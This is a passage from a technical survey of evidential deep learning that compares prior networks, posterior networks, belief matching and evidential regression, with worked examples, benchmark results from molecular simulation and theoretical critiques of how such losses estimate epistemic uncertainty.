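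No theorem guarantees that the output will be flat for outliers unlike those in training. The method assumes that the training outliers represent those the network will receive later. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* acknowledges that the true distribution of outliers is unknown, and suggests either generating points along the edge of the training data or using a different dataset. In the paper's artificial problem, Malinin and Gales placed the outliers in a thin shell around the data. This is easy for two-dimensional data, but there is no obvious way to do it for photographs. Ulmer and colleagues list several later methods that train a second, generative network to produce the outliers, so they need a good generator instead of outlier data.

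In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) call it hopeless to describe everything outside the training distribution with a set of examples. When they trained a prior network on MNIST digits with images of clothing as the outliers, it detected other clothing images perfectly but handwritten Japanese characters much less reliably. They also object that nothing limits the total evidence a prior network can assign. Its Dirichlet parameters are exponentials of raw scores, which can keep growing far from the data, so the evidence may be largest where there are no training examples.

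### Pseudo-counts from a density

Posterior networks limit the evidence through the form of the output layer. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network without its final layer, first maps the input x to a short vector of features z. For each class, a density model then estimates how concentrated the training examples of that class are around z. The network multiplies this density by N_k, the number of training examples in the class, and adds the result to a flat prior:

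e_k = N_k × density of class k at z

alpha_k = 1 + e_k

The product is called a pseudo-count because it takes the place of the observed cases in the coin example. The density model is a normalizing flow, which passes a simple distribution such as a Gaussian through a chain of invertible functions. A flow can take complicated shapes, but its total probability is always one, so the evidence for class k adds up to exactly N_k over the whole feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. Raising the evidence around the training examples lowers it elsewhere, even without outliers in the training data.

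For example, suppose the feature z is a single number and there are two classes, A with 600 training examples and B with 400. In each class z follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for A and on 4 for B.

| Input | Density of A | Density of B | Pseudo-counts | Dirichlet parameters | Probability of A | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, z = 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.0009 | 211.2 and 0.35 | (212.2, 1.35) | 0.99 | 0.009 |
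| Between the classes, z = 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 32.4 and 21.6 | (33.4, 22.6) | 0.60 | 0.036 |
| Remote, z = 8 | about 0 | 0.0001 | 0 and 0.05 | (1.00, 1.05) | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The remote input is closer to class B, and an ordinary softmax classifier could assign it to B with near certainty. Here the prior outweighs the tiny pseudo-count, so the prediction is roughly even. The prediction for the input between the classes is also uncertain, but its low vacuity shows that the uncertainty comes from class overlap rather than a lack of data.

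Pseudo-counts can still be far from real counts, because the budget limits the total evidence but not the evidence at any single point, where the density can exceed one. If the standard deviation of class A were 0.1, the pseudo-count at its centre would be about 2,400, four times the number of examples in the class. The encoder learns at the same time as the flows, so it can increase the evidence on training examples by packing their features more tightly.

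The training loss is the expected cross-entropy, ψ(S) − ψ(alpha_c), minus lambda times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. The entropy term favours wide distributions, but Charpentier and colleagues set lambda to only 0.00001 and report that the results depend little on its value.

To test how much the density matters, they removed the flows from a network that diagnoses faults in electric motors. The network became much worse at detecting unfamiliar fault types, but its accuracy also fell from 98% to 55%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the density on uncertainty. Training the flows after the encoder was finished preserved the accuracy but detected unfamiliar faults less well than training the two together.

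### One density for all classes

A separate density for each class becomes expensive when there are many classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, use one density for the whole training set and leave the choice between classes to an ordinary softmax layer. If q_k is the softmax probability of class k, the output is

n = N_H × density at z

alpha_k = 1 + n × q_k

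p_k = (1 + n × q_k) / (K + n)

The prediction is a weighted average of the softmax output, with weight n, and a uniform prior, with weight K. If the softmax layer gives 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, the predicted probability of the favoured class is 0.86 when n = 18 and 0.504 when n = 0.02. Prior networks and the original posterior networks were designed for classification, but the same update works for any outcome with an exponential-family distribution, such as a Gaussian for continuous quantities or a Poisson for counts.

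N_H is the certainty budget for a feature space with H dimensions. Ulmer and colleagues note that it could simply be the number of training examples, but that the inventors recommend a value that grows with H:

log N_H = ½ (H log 2π + log(H + 1))

High-dimensional densities tend to be very small, and this budget compensates for that. If the features follow a standard Gaussian, the evidence at its centre is √(H + 1), or about 3.3 units with ten dimensions. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so doubling the training set does not change the budget. This weakens the case for interpreting n as a count of observations.

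Charpentier and colleagues also combine several of these networks by adding their evidence. If five networks each output 10 units, the total is 50, even though all five were trained on the same data. The sum would be a correct Bayesian update only if each network had been trained on separate observations.

### What the guarantee covers

If a natural posterior network's encoder uses ReLU units, multiplying almost any input x by an ever larger number provably drives the density at the resulting features to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior.

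The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each one. A ray from the origin eventually stays in one region. If the rows of that region's weight matrix are linearly independent, the features go to infinity along almost every ray. The theorem also assumes the density has bounded derivatives, which rules out ever-narrower spikes far from the data. Charpentier and colleagues consider both conditions realistic for trained networks.

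The guarantee applies to inputs of extreme size, such as a sensor reading a million times larger than normal or an image with pixel values far outside their usual range. It does not cover the evidence a network assigns to a photograph of an unknown animal, because the photograph's pixel values are in the same range as those of the training photographs.

For unfamiliar inputs, the method depends on the density being accurate in feature space and on those inputs having unfamiliar features. The second condition can fail because the encoder learns only what helps with the task. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. If its features do not represent colour, it will probably miss a change of colour, however good the density estimate is. They consider it reasonable to define unfamiliar inputs relative to the task. That definition is less reasonable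 if the new colour means the object belongs to a category the network has never seen.

The certainty budget has the same limitation because it applies to the feature space, not to the inputs. An encoder can map any number of inputs to the same high-density point, and all of them receive the same evidence. Estimating the density of the raw images would avoid this, but earlier generative models that did so could not reliably distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. A small feature space makes the density easier to estimate but discards more of the information that might reveal an unfamiliar input. In experiments with the original posterior network, Charpentier and colleagues found that performance fell when the feature space had too many dimensions.

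Users of either method must supply class labels and choose the flow type and the number of feature dimensions. Natural posterior networks also require a choice of budget, and their inventors trained the flow separately before and after joint training to improve the uncertainty estimates.

### Belief matching

Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, use neither outliers nor a density. Their method, belief matching, treats the label of each training example as one observation that updates a Dirichlet prior. Since most inputs occur only once in a training set, a flat prior over ten classes becomes (2, 1, ..., 1), which gives the correct class a probability of only 2/11, or 0.18. A much weaker prior would let the label count for more, but the resulting small parameters produce enormous gradients. Joo and colleagues therefore keep the flat prior and reduce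 its influence in the loss:

loss = ψ(S) − ψ(alpha_c) + lambda × KL( Dir(alpha) ‖ Dir(1, ..., 1) )

This loss is variational, so minimizing it with lambda = 1 brings the output as close as possible to the exact Bayesian posterior. For an example with label c, the minimum is at alpha_c = 1 + 1/lambda, with every other parameter equal to 1. With lambda = 0.01, alpha_c is 101, the same target that Malinin and Gales set by hand. Unlike the penalty in the original evidential network, this one also applies to evidence for the true class, which keeps that evidence finite.

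The user needs to supply only the labels and lambda, and processing each example takes about as much computation as with softmax. Joo and colleagues claim no guarantee for inputs far from the training data. An untrained network usually has scores z_k near zero, so alpha_k = exp(z_k) is close to 1 for every class, but no term in the loss keeps these parameters near 1 for inputs outside the training set.

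The entropy term in the posterior network's loss differs from this KL penalty only by a constant, so the two methods have the same loss for the same lambda. Shen and colleagues prove that the part of the reverse prior network's loss that applies to familiar inputs is also equivalent. In practice, these methods therefore differ mostly in the last two columns below.

| Method | Loss | Prior | Outlier data | Output form |
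|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential network | Expected squared error plus KL penalty on wrong-class evidence | Flat | None | alpha_k = 1 + max(0, z_k) |
| Prior network (2018) | Forward KL to a sharp or flat target | Flat | Required | alpha_k = exp(z_k) |
| Prior network (2019) | Reverse KL to a sharp or flat target | Flat | Required | alpha_k = exp(z_k) |
| Belief matching | Expected cross-entropy plus KL to the prior | Flat | None | alpha_k = exp(z_k) |
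| Posterior network | Expected cross-entropy minus weighted entropy | Flat | None | alpha_k = 1 + class count × class density |
| Natural posterior network | Expected cross-entropy minus weighted entropy | Flat | None | alpha_k = 1 + budget × density × softmax probability |

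## Evidential regression and its prediction intervals

Amini and colleagues assume that each continuous outcome y, such as a distance, comes from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and variance. Their network outputs the four parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution for each prediction.

### Four outputs and their loss

The outputs gamma, nu, alpha and beta describe a way of generating an outcome in three steps:

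1. Draw a variance σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters alpha and beta.
2. Draw a mean μ from a Gaussian centred on gamma, with variance σ²/nu.
3. Draw y from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ².

The aleatoric uncertainty is the expected noise in the last step, and the epistemic uncertainty is the spread of μ:

prediction = gamma

aleatoric variance = beta / (alpha − 1)

epistemic variance = beta / (nu (alpha − 1))

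The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by nu, just as the average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. Nu therefore acts like a sample size, although, as in classification, it is not a real count. The network applies SoftPlus to keep nu and beta positive, and adds 1 to alpha because the variances are finite only when alpha exceeds 1.

The training data contain outcomes but no values of μ or σ². The loss therefore averages over both, which turns the Gaussian into a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails:

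p(y) = St(y; gamma, beta(1 + nu)/(nu alpha), 2 alpha)

The three arguments after y are the centre, the squared scale and the degrees of freedom. More degrees of freedom bring the curve closer to a Gaussian. With Ω = 2 beta(1 + nu), the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = ½ log(π/nu) − alpha log Ω + (alpha + ½) log(nu(y − gamma)² + Ω) + log Γ(alpha) − log Γ(alpha + ½)

Amini and colleagues add a penalty on evidence for wrong predictions:

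loss = NLL + lambda × |y − gamma| × (2 nu + alpha)

The classification penalty can't be applied directly to regression because the KL divergence from an NIG distribution with zero evidence is undefined. When Amini and colleagues substituted a tiny amount of evidence, the results were so sensitive to the amount that no value of lambda worked.

### How to check an interval

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For a Student-t with alpha = 2 and a scale of 1, the 95% interval is gamma ± 2.78, compared with ± 1.96 for a Gaussian of the same scale.

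Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases and a model predicts the true mean of each. The outcomes have Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of the cases and 3 in the other half. The table compares three sets of supposed 95% intervals.

| Intervals | Half-width, quiet cases | Half-width, noisy cases | Outcomes covered | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 4.93 | 4.93 | 950 | 4.93 |
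| Correct for each case | 1.96 | 5.88 | 950 | 3.92 |
| Half the correct width | 0.98 | 2.94 | 673 | 1.96 |

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The first two sets both reach 95%, but the first covers all the quiet cases and only 90% of the noisy ones. The two sets also differ in sharpness, which is the average width of the intervals. The second set, which has the correct intervals, is narrower on average for the same coverage. Sharpness is meaningful only alongside coverage, as the last row shows.

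A coverage curve plots observed coverage against stated coverage, with the count repeated at every level from 0 to 100%. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and a calibration error summarizes the curve's distance from that line. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, use the area between the curve and the diagonal, which they call the miscalibration area.

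Many studies also report Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is 1 if the cases fall in the same order when sorted by either quantity and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Like AUROC, it ignores scale, so it is the same for the last two rows. Even correct interval widths give a correlation well below 1, because the outcome of a noisy case can land close to its prediction by chance.

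### Toy data, benchmarks and depth

Amini and colleagues first tested evidential regression on a cubic curve, y = x³, with added noise of standard deviation 3. They trained on inputs between −4 and 4 and tested on inputs out to ±6. With lambda = 0.01, the epistemic uncertainty was low inside the training range and grew outside it. With smaller values of lambda, the uncertainty outside the range decayed towards zero. Someone without data from outside the range could not directly tell which value was right.

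They then used nine standard regression datasets, covering subjects such as house prices and concrete strength, and took the dropout and ensemble results from earlier publications. The evidential network had the lowest average NLL on seven datasets and was within the margin of error on the other two. Its largest clear gain was on a protein dataset, where its NLL was 2.63, compared with 2.83 for ensembles and 2.89 for dropout. Dropout made smaller prediction errors on six of the nine datasets. NLL evaluates the whole predictive distribution, so these results support the Student-t as a description of the outcomes, but they do not test how the network divides its variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

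The largest experiment was depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to whatever each pixel of a photograph shows. The training set had over 27,000 images of indoor scenes, and lambda was 0.1. The evidential network was about as accurate as an ensemble of five, with a fifth of the parameters. Its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. As Amini and colleagues discarded more of the most uncertain pixels, the error on the rest fell steadily.

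Amini et al. used outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset as unfamiliar inputs. The evidential network's uncertainty rose clearly on these scenes, and they describe its separation of familiar from unfamiliar inputs as on a par with the other methods. In a reply to reviewers, they agreed that nothing in the method guarantees high uncertainty far from the training data, and said their claim that uncertainty rises there was based on the experiments.

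### Why the likelihood cannot identify the split

Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, pointed out that fitting the three parameters of a Student-t distribution cannot determine the four parameters of an NIG distribution. The Student-t's centre fixes gamma and its degrees of freedom fix alpha, but nu and beta affect the likelihood only through its scale.

With alpha = 2, the squared scale is beta(1 + nu)/(2 nu). It equals 1 whenever beta = 2 nu/(1 + nu), which every row of this table satisfies:

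| nu | beta | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty for an error of 1, before lambda | Coverage of 95% intervals from the epistemic part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 95% |

All four rows have the same predictive distribution, so their likelihoods are equal however much data is collected. But the top row describes a noisy quantity whose mean is fairly well known, while the bottom row describes an almost noiseless quantity whose mean is very uncertain.

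The penalty does differ between the rows, but for a reason unrelated to the data. It shrinks as nu shrinks, and changing beta can always keep the likelihood the same, so the total loss is lowest as nu approaches zero, where the whole variance of 2 counts as epistemic. This holds for any input with nonzero prediction error, including one in a densely sampled region where all the error is noise.

The last column assumes that outcomes follow this Student-t distribution and that the user builds Gaussian intervals from the epistemic variance alone. Coverage improves as the split becomes more extreme. This matters for the depth experiment because Amini and colleagues computed its calibration curves from the epistemic uncertainty. One would expect a low calibration error in that experiment if the epistemic part contained nearly all the variance, including noise.

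*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics study that uses evidential regression, notes the same degeneracy in the learned parameters.

### What training produces in practice

If the best value of nu is zero everywhere, it is odd that the method gives sensible-looking results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) try to explain this by training 50 networks on the cubic problem and tracking the parameters across epochs.

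They found that training stops long before nu reaches zero. The penalty pushes nu down at a rate proportional to the current prediction error. The push is strong in the first epochs, when errors are large, and fades as the fit improves. The final nu is therefore lower where the network was slow to fit the curve. The other parameters delay the fall further, because the optimizer has to find the right Student-t width before it drifts along the line of equally good solutions.

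Meinert and colleagues conclude that the epistemic estimate is a proxy for how quickly the network converged at each point. Its numerical value has no standard Bayesian or frequentist meaning, and only relative differences are informative. The proxy may still be useful, since regions that are hard to fit often have little data. But it also depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate and lambda, none of which measures how informative the data are.

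The aleatoric estimate was wrong too. It peaked at about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution, by contrast, came out close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore propose different readings of the same outputs:

aleatoric standard deviation = √(beta(1 + nu)/(alpha nu))

epistemic score = 1/√nu

The epistemic score is now relative to the noise and has no units, so it cannot serve as the width of an interval.

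The error term in the penalty causes a second problem. Noisy outcomes produce large errors even when the predicted mean is perfect, so noise lowers nu and appears as epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues tested this with a flat line interrupted by one narrow pulse, which the network was bound to miss. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the pulse and 0.1 to the right. The epistemic uncertainty should be symmetric around the pulse, since the network misses it from both sides, but under the original loss it was lopsided. A modified loss that divides each error by the predicted noise width restored the symmetry. Amini and colleagues had made a similar adjustment in a supplementary experiment with uneven noise.

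On the depth data, the new epistemic score was less useful than the original one. The original score was nearly identical to the Student-t width, which one would naturally read as noise. Meinert and colleagues then trained a non-evidential network to predict a Gaussian mean and variance, and used its standard deviation as the uncertainty. After 26,000 training steps, this uncertainty was well calibrated. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor scenes from outdoor driving. They speculate that a predicted noise width is far too large wherever the model fits poorly. If so, the depth results show that a learned width can flag unfamiliar images, and a second-order distribution may not be necessary for that.

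They nevertheless defend the method as a heuristic. If high uncertainty only triggers a handover to a person, its exact value matters little, and evidential regression needs neither outlier data nor several networks. Results with the original loss also varied much less between random starts than results with their own simplified version. However, they reject reading the outputs as a measurement of uncertainty. They also suspect that no method that learns a second-order distribution purely by minimizing a loss can separate the two uncertainties exactly.

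### Later versions

Meinert and Lavin proposed giving up one free parameter by fixing the ratio r between the evidence for the mean and the evidence for the variance. The user chooses r, and the likelihood then determines the remaining parameters, so the penalty becomes unnecessary. However, r sets the overall scale of the uncertainties, so a user who needs their absolute size has to rescale them afterwards.

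The same paper extends the method to several outcomes at once. It replaces the inverse-gamma distribution with an inverse-Wishart distribution, which describes a whole covariance matrix, so the network can learn that errors in two outcomes tend to occur together. For three outcomes, the network needs ten outputs. Research on this extension grew slowly. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, counted only one earlier study of it.

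Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, address a training failure like the one Pandey and Yu found in classifiers, which here occurs when alpha is close to 1. Their remedy is an extra term:

−|y − gamma| × log(exp(alpha − 1) − 1)

With SoftPlus, the logarithm equals the raw score from which alpha is computed, so the term raises that score at a rate equal to the prediction error, however flat the activation function is.

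On the depth data, the extra term reduced the calibration error from 0.137 to 0.029 in normal training, and from 0.226 to 0.024 when Ye and colleagues started the networks with alpha near 1. The gain is large, but Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033 for the original method on the same dataset, so differences in training setup can evidently matter as much as the new term. The term also acts on alpha and leaves the trade-off between nu and beta unchanged, so it does not identify the split.

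The original formulation remains in use. *Trust It or Not* (2026), which reconstructs 3D scenes from images, applies the original likelihood and penalty separately to each coordinate of a point. *EviDep* (2026), which estimates depression from audio and video, combines NIG outputs from several branches of a network. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, more cautiously treats directly predicted NIG parameters as operational quantities, to be validated by calibration, correlation with error and the quality of the final image.

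### Tests with known noise

Nobody knows the true aleatoric uncertainty of real data. Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, avoided this problem by adding the noise themselves. They used two tasks, fitting a straight line with 90,000 training points and predicting the total brightness of simulated 32 × 32 pixel galaxy images with 4,500 training images. For each task, they added noise to either the input or the outcome at three levels, for twelve experiments in total. When the noise was on the input, they calculated how much of it should reach the outcome.

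Nevin and colleagues tested the evidential method in its most favorable form, with the noise-adjusted penalty and the Student-t width that Meinert and colleagues recommend. They compared it with an ensemble of ten networks that each predict a mean and a variance. For both methods, the estimated noise rose with the true noise.

The absolute values were much less reliable. Nevin and colleagues called an experiment calibrated if the true noise lay within one standard deviation of the average estimate, using the standard deviation of the estimates across the test set. The ensemble was calibrated in seven of the twelve experiments and evidential regression in two. Evidential regression mostly overestimated low noise and underestimated medium and high noise. Both methods did worst on images with noisy pixels.

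A method whose estimates barely vary fails this criterion more easily, since even a small bias is enough. We can therefore infer little about the size of the errors from the count of two against seven. Within each experiment, the noise was Gaussian and equally strong for every input, which should be an easy case.

### Molecules and interatomic potentials

Chemists and materials scientists have tested evidential regression more thoroughly than researchers in most other fields. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Neural networks can make these predictions far faster than quantum-mechanical calculations, but a simulation can fail when the atoms move into arrangements unlike the training data. A good uncertainty estimate would help researchers detect this early and choose which arrangements to calculate quantum-mechanically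 and add to the training set.

This setting favours the method. The training forces are calculated, not measured, so they contain little random noise, and Tan and colleagues treat them as having none. However, Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, count approximations in the quantum calculations as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Even so, a method that attributes nearly all variance to epistemic uncertainty will be less wrong here than with noisy data.

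Tan and colleagues compared evidential regression with ensembles, with networks that predict a mean and a variance, and with a Gaussian mixture model, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. On ten small molecules, with test structures from the same simulations as the training data, evidential regression scored best on every metric except the miscalibration area. Its uncertainties spanned eight orders of magnitude, which they attribute to nu, alpha and beta shrinking towards zero during training.

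The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar structures. For ammonia, they trained on 78 low-energy arrangements and tested at up to twenty times the highest training energy. Ensembles and the mixture model did better than evidential regression on every measure. On silica glass, evidential regression was arguably the worst at ranking errors. When they used each method to choose new training structures for the glass, evidential regression selected arrangements with lower energies than any in the training set, while the other methods moved towards high energies. They concluded that evidential regression was not preferable in any of the three cases.

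In *Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024) blamed such results on the models' design. Their version, eIP, estimates uncertainty for the force on each atom, lets that uncertainty differ by direction, and replaces the Gaussian assumption with quantile regression, which suits skewed errors better. Removing any of these three features made the results worse.

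When eIP was trained on between 1% and 100% of a set of 400,000 molecular structures, its average uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. The prediction error also fell, so an estimate that only tracked the error would have fallen too. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was between 0.74 and 0.86 for familiar molecules. On silica glass, eIP matched the accuracy of an ensemble of four models, had a slightly higher AUROC for detecting large errors, and took about a quarter as long to train.

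However, all of eIP's scores were rankings. *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested eIP's 95% intervals on simulated liquid water and found that they contained only 65% of the outcomes. The paper's own model, e²IP, uses multivariate evidential regression to predict a full covariance matrix for each force. This matrix rotates with the molecule, whereas eIP's separate variances for the x, y and z axes change their meaning when the molecule rotates.

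| Method on liquid water | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Calibration error | Energy score | Time per atom (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.386 | 25.5% | 0.380 | 0.64 | 0.463 |
| Same ensemble, rescaled | 0.386 | 93.1% | 0.256 | 0.67 | 0.463 |
| Ensemble with predicted variances | 0.492 | 97.0% | 0.139 | 0.73 | 0.463 |
| eIP | 0.499 | 65.2% | 0.314 | 2.15 | 0.094 |
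| e²IP | 0.471 | 91.0% | 0.114 | 0.68 | 0.102 |

Raw ensemble disagreement, which was never meant to include all sources of error, did even worse than eIP as an interval. Multiplying the ensemble's variance by one constant, chosen on separate data, brought coverage at the 95% level close to target. The rescaled ensemble's calibration error stayed high because its intervals at other levels were too wide, so coverage at a single level can mislead. Across the whole calibration curve, e²IP was the best of the five methods. The energy score compares samples from the predicted distribution with the true force, and lower scores are better. Wang and colleagues describe e²IP's energy score as the best of all the methods, but the scores they report are slightly lower for both versions of the plain ensemble.

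The pattern was similar for two small molecules. On aspirin, e²IP had a calibration error of 0.079, against 0.110 for eIP and 0.423 for the rescaled ensemble, though the ensemble predicted forces more accurately. On azobenzene, e²IP had both the lowest calibration error and the most accurate force predictions.

These results are the best evidence so far that an evidential regression model can produce usable intervals in one pass, but they do not validate its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In the likelihood of e²IP, the evidence for the mean appears only in combination with the covariance matrix, so a change in one can offset a change in the other, as with nu and beta. The penalty also favours less evidence here. However, Wang and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate ranked force errors on water better than ensemble disagreement, with a correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.61.

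To test performance on unfamiliar structures, they trained the models on silica glass simulated at low temperatures and slow deformation, then tested them on hotter, faster-deforming glass. The rank correlation was 0.775 for e²IP and 0.790 for an ensemble of five, but e²IP's force errors were 47% larger. They reported no coverage for this test, so it remains unclear whether the intervals achieve their nominal coverage on unfamiliar structures, where they matter most in a simulation.

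## What the training objectives converge to as data grows

The likelihood used in evidential regression determines the width of the predicted distribution but not how much of that width is epistemic uncertainty. A broader problem, which classification losses also raise, is that most evidential losses leave some epistemic uncertainty on inputs like those in training, even with unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and an optimizer that always finds the minimum of the loss. Under those conditions it should disappear. The loss itself causes the problem, so neither more data nor better optimization removes it.

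### A coin and two requirements

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, reduce the problem to N tosses of a single coin. The model has no inputs and outputs only a distribution over p, the probability of heads. They require that, on average, the model's uncertainty never rises as N grows and that it falls at some point. They also require the distribution to concentrate entirely on the coin's true probability as N goes to infinity.

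Without a penalty, minimizing either the expected cross-entropy or the expected squared error leads to complete certainty, regardless of the amount of data. Each loss scores every candidate value of p against the label and averages the scores over the predicted distribution. Both scores are convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing the distribution with a point mass at its mean never increases the loss. The minimum is a point mass at the observed frequency, which is 0.7 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and also after 700 heads in 1,000.

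The KL penalty prevents this collapse, but it differs from a Bayesian prior in one important way. Bayesian inference uses one prior for the whole dataset, so the prior matters less as observations accumulate. The evidential loss adds a penalty for every training example. The penalty therefore grows as fast as the rest of the loss, and its influence never fades. For h heads and t tails, the expected cross-entropy has these minima:

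one prior for the dataset: Beta(1 + h, 1 + t)

one prior for each toss: Beta(1 + h/(N × lambda), 1 + t/(N × lambda))

The table compares them, with lambda = 0.01 in the version that has one prior per toss.

| Heads | One prior for the dataset | Standard deviation | One prior for each toss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | (2, 1) | 0.24 | (101, 1) | 0.010 |
| 7 of 10 | (8, 4) | 0.13 | (71, 31) | 0.045 |
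| 70 of 100 | (71, 31) | 0.045 | (71, 31) | 0.045 |
| 700 of 1,000 | (701, 301) | 0.014 | (71, 31) | 0.045 |

With one prior per toss, the model always outputs the answer that would be right after 100 tosses, however many tosses there actually were. After a single toss it is nearly certain that p is about 0.99, so its uncertainty then rises as more data arrives.

Bengs and colleagues note that lambda could decrease as N grows. Setting lambda to 1/N would reproduce the Bayesian answer for the coin. They object that the user would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. In a network with inputs, a single lambda also cannot suit every input, because the number of relevant examples differs from one input to the next.

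Their own simulation does not show this failure. They used the squared error and computed the loss-minimizing distributions numerically for up to 100,000 tosses. For a fair coin at lambda = 1, the entropy fell as they require, from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, on a scale where 0 means a single value and 9.97 means a flat distribution. The entropy stays the same when N and lambda both increase tenfold. For example, it is 8.19 both for 100 tosses with lambda = 1 and for 1,000 tosses with lambda = 10. This matches a loss with a single penalty for the whole dataset, so the simulation appears to use that loss instead of the one in the theorems.

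### Why a label does not reveal a spread

A different loss might avoid these problems. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) look for one in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* by extending proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Cross-entropy is strictly proper. For someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, the expected cross-entropy loss is 0.61 for reporting 0.7, 0.69 for reporting 0.5 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9.

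In the second-order version, the belief is a distribution over p. The expected loss of a report is its average score against labels generated by drawing p from the belief and then drawing a label using that p. A proper rule would make this loss lowest when the report matches the belief.

The probability of a single label depends only on the mean of the belief. The beliefs (8, 2) and (800, 200) both give the first class probability 0.8, so any report has the same expected loss under both, and the best report for one is also the best for the other. A strictly proper second-order rule must make each belief the unique best report for someone who holds it, so no such rule can be built from single labels.

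Under the averaged losses used in practice, reporting the true belief does not even tie for the lowest expected loss. For someone who believes (8, 2), the expected squared error is 0.349 for reporting (8, 2) but 0.320 for reporting (800, 200), so overconfidence lowers the loss. A penalty removes this advantage, but the best width for the reported distribution then depends on the penalty weight lambda instead of on the belief.

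The main theorem in the 2023 paper shows that no loss in either of two broad groups is proper. The first group contains continuous losses that fall exactly when the mean probability of the observed class rises. The second contains losses, such as penalized losses, that can be lower for a flatter distribution even though it gives the observed class less probability, subject to an additional condition on how the losses for the other classes compare. Bengs and colleagues prove a similar result for regression and show that it applies to the loss of Amini and colleagues.

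The theorem is too strong as stated for the continuous losses. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction satisfies the condition, yet it is proper because no reported distribution has a lower expected loss than the true belief. It is not strictly proper, because all distributions with the same mean have the same expected loss, so this loss does not train a network to output a distribution of the right width.

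The usual statistical way to estimate a second-order distribution requires a sample of probabilities drawn from it. Bengs and colleagues point out that such data cannot exist, because the true probability for a given input is a constant. They conclude that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences the reported uncertainty. Shen and colleagues reply that the impossibility result applies only to losses that score a distribution against single labels. A network can learn to match a sensible target distribution if another procedure supplies one first, for example from the spread of several trained models' predictions.

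### Retraining as a standard

The requirements for the coin specify which way uncertainty should move as data accumulates, but not how large it should be for a given training set. To define that size, Jürgens and colleagues repeatedly draw a fresh training set of size N, train an ordinary network on it, and record its prediction for a particular input. The distribution of these predictions is the reference distribution. An evidential network trained on one dataset of size N should ideally output a distribution close to it.

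Evidential losses fall into two groups, depending on whether they average before or after scoring. An inner loss averages the predictions over the second-order distribution and scores the result once. An outer loss scores each candidate prediction and then averages the scores over that distribution. Of the three losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered, the negative log marginal likelihood is an inner loss, while the expected cross-entropy and expected squared error are outer losses. Evidential regression uses an inner loss.

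Without a penalty, an inner loss depends only on the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, so it does not determine the width. The NIG distribution has a similar ambiguity. Count data are the exception. For these, the network outputs a Gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson distribution, and the resulting predictions follow a negative binomial distribution, which determines both Gamma parameters. The width is therefore unique, but not necessarily correct. If the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, for reasons not captured by the inputs, the network's output includes the extra variation as uncertainty about the rate, even with unlimited data.

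For outer losses without a penalty, Jürgens and colleagues prove that one minimizer assigns a point mass to every training input. This extends the coin result to flexible networks that take inputs, and it covers classification, regression and counts. A point mass cannot match the reference distribution for any realistic training set, because retraining on new data always changes the predictions somewhat.

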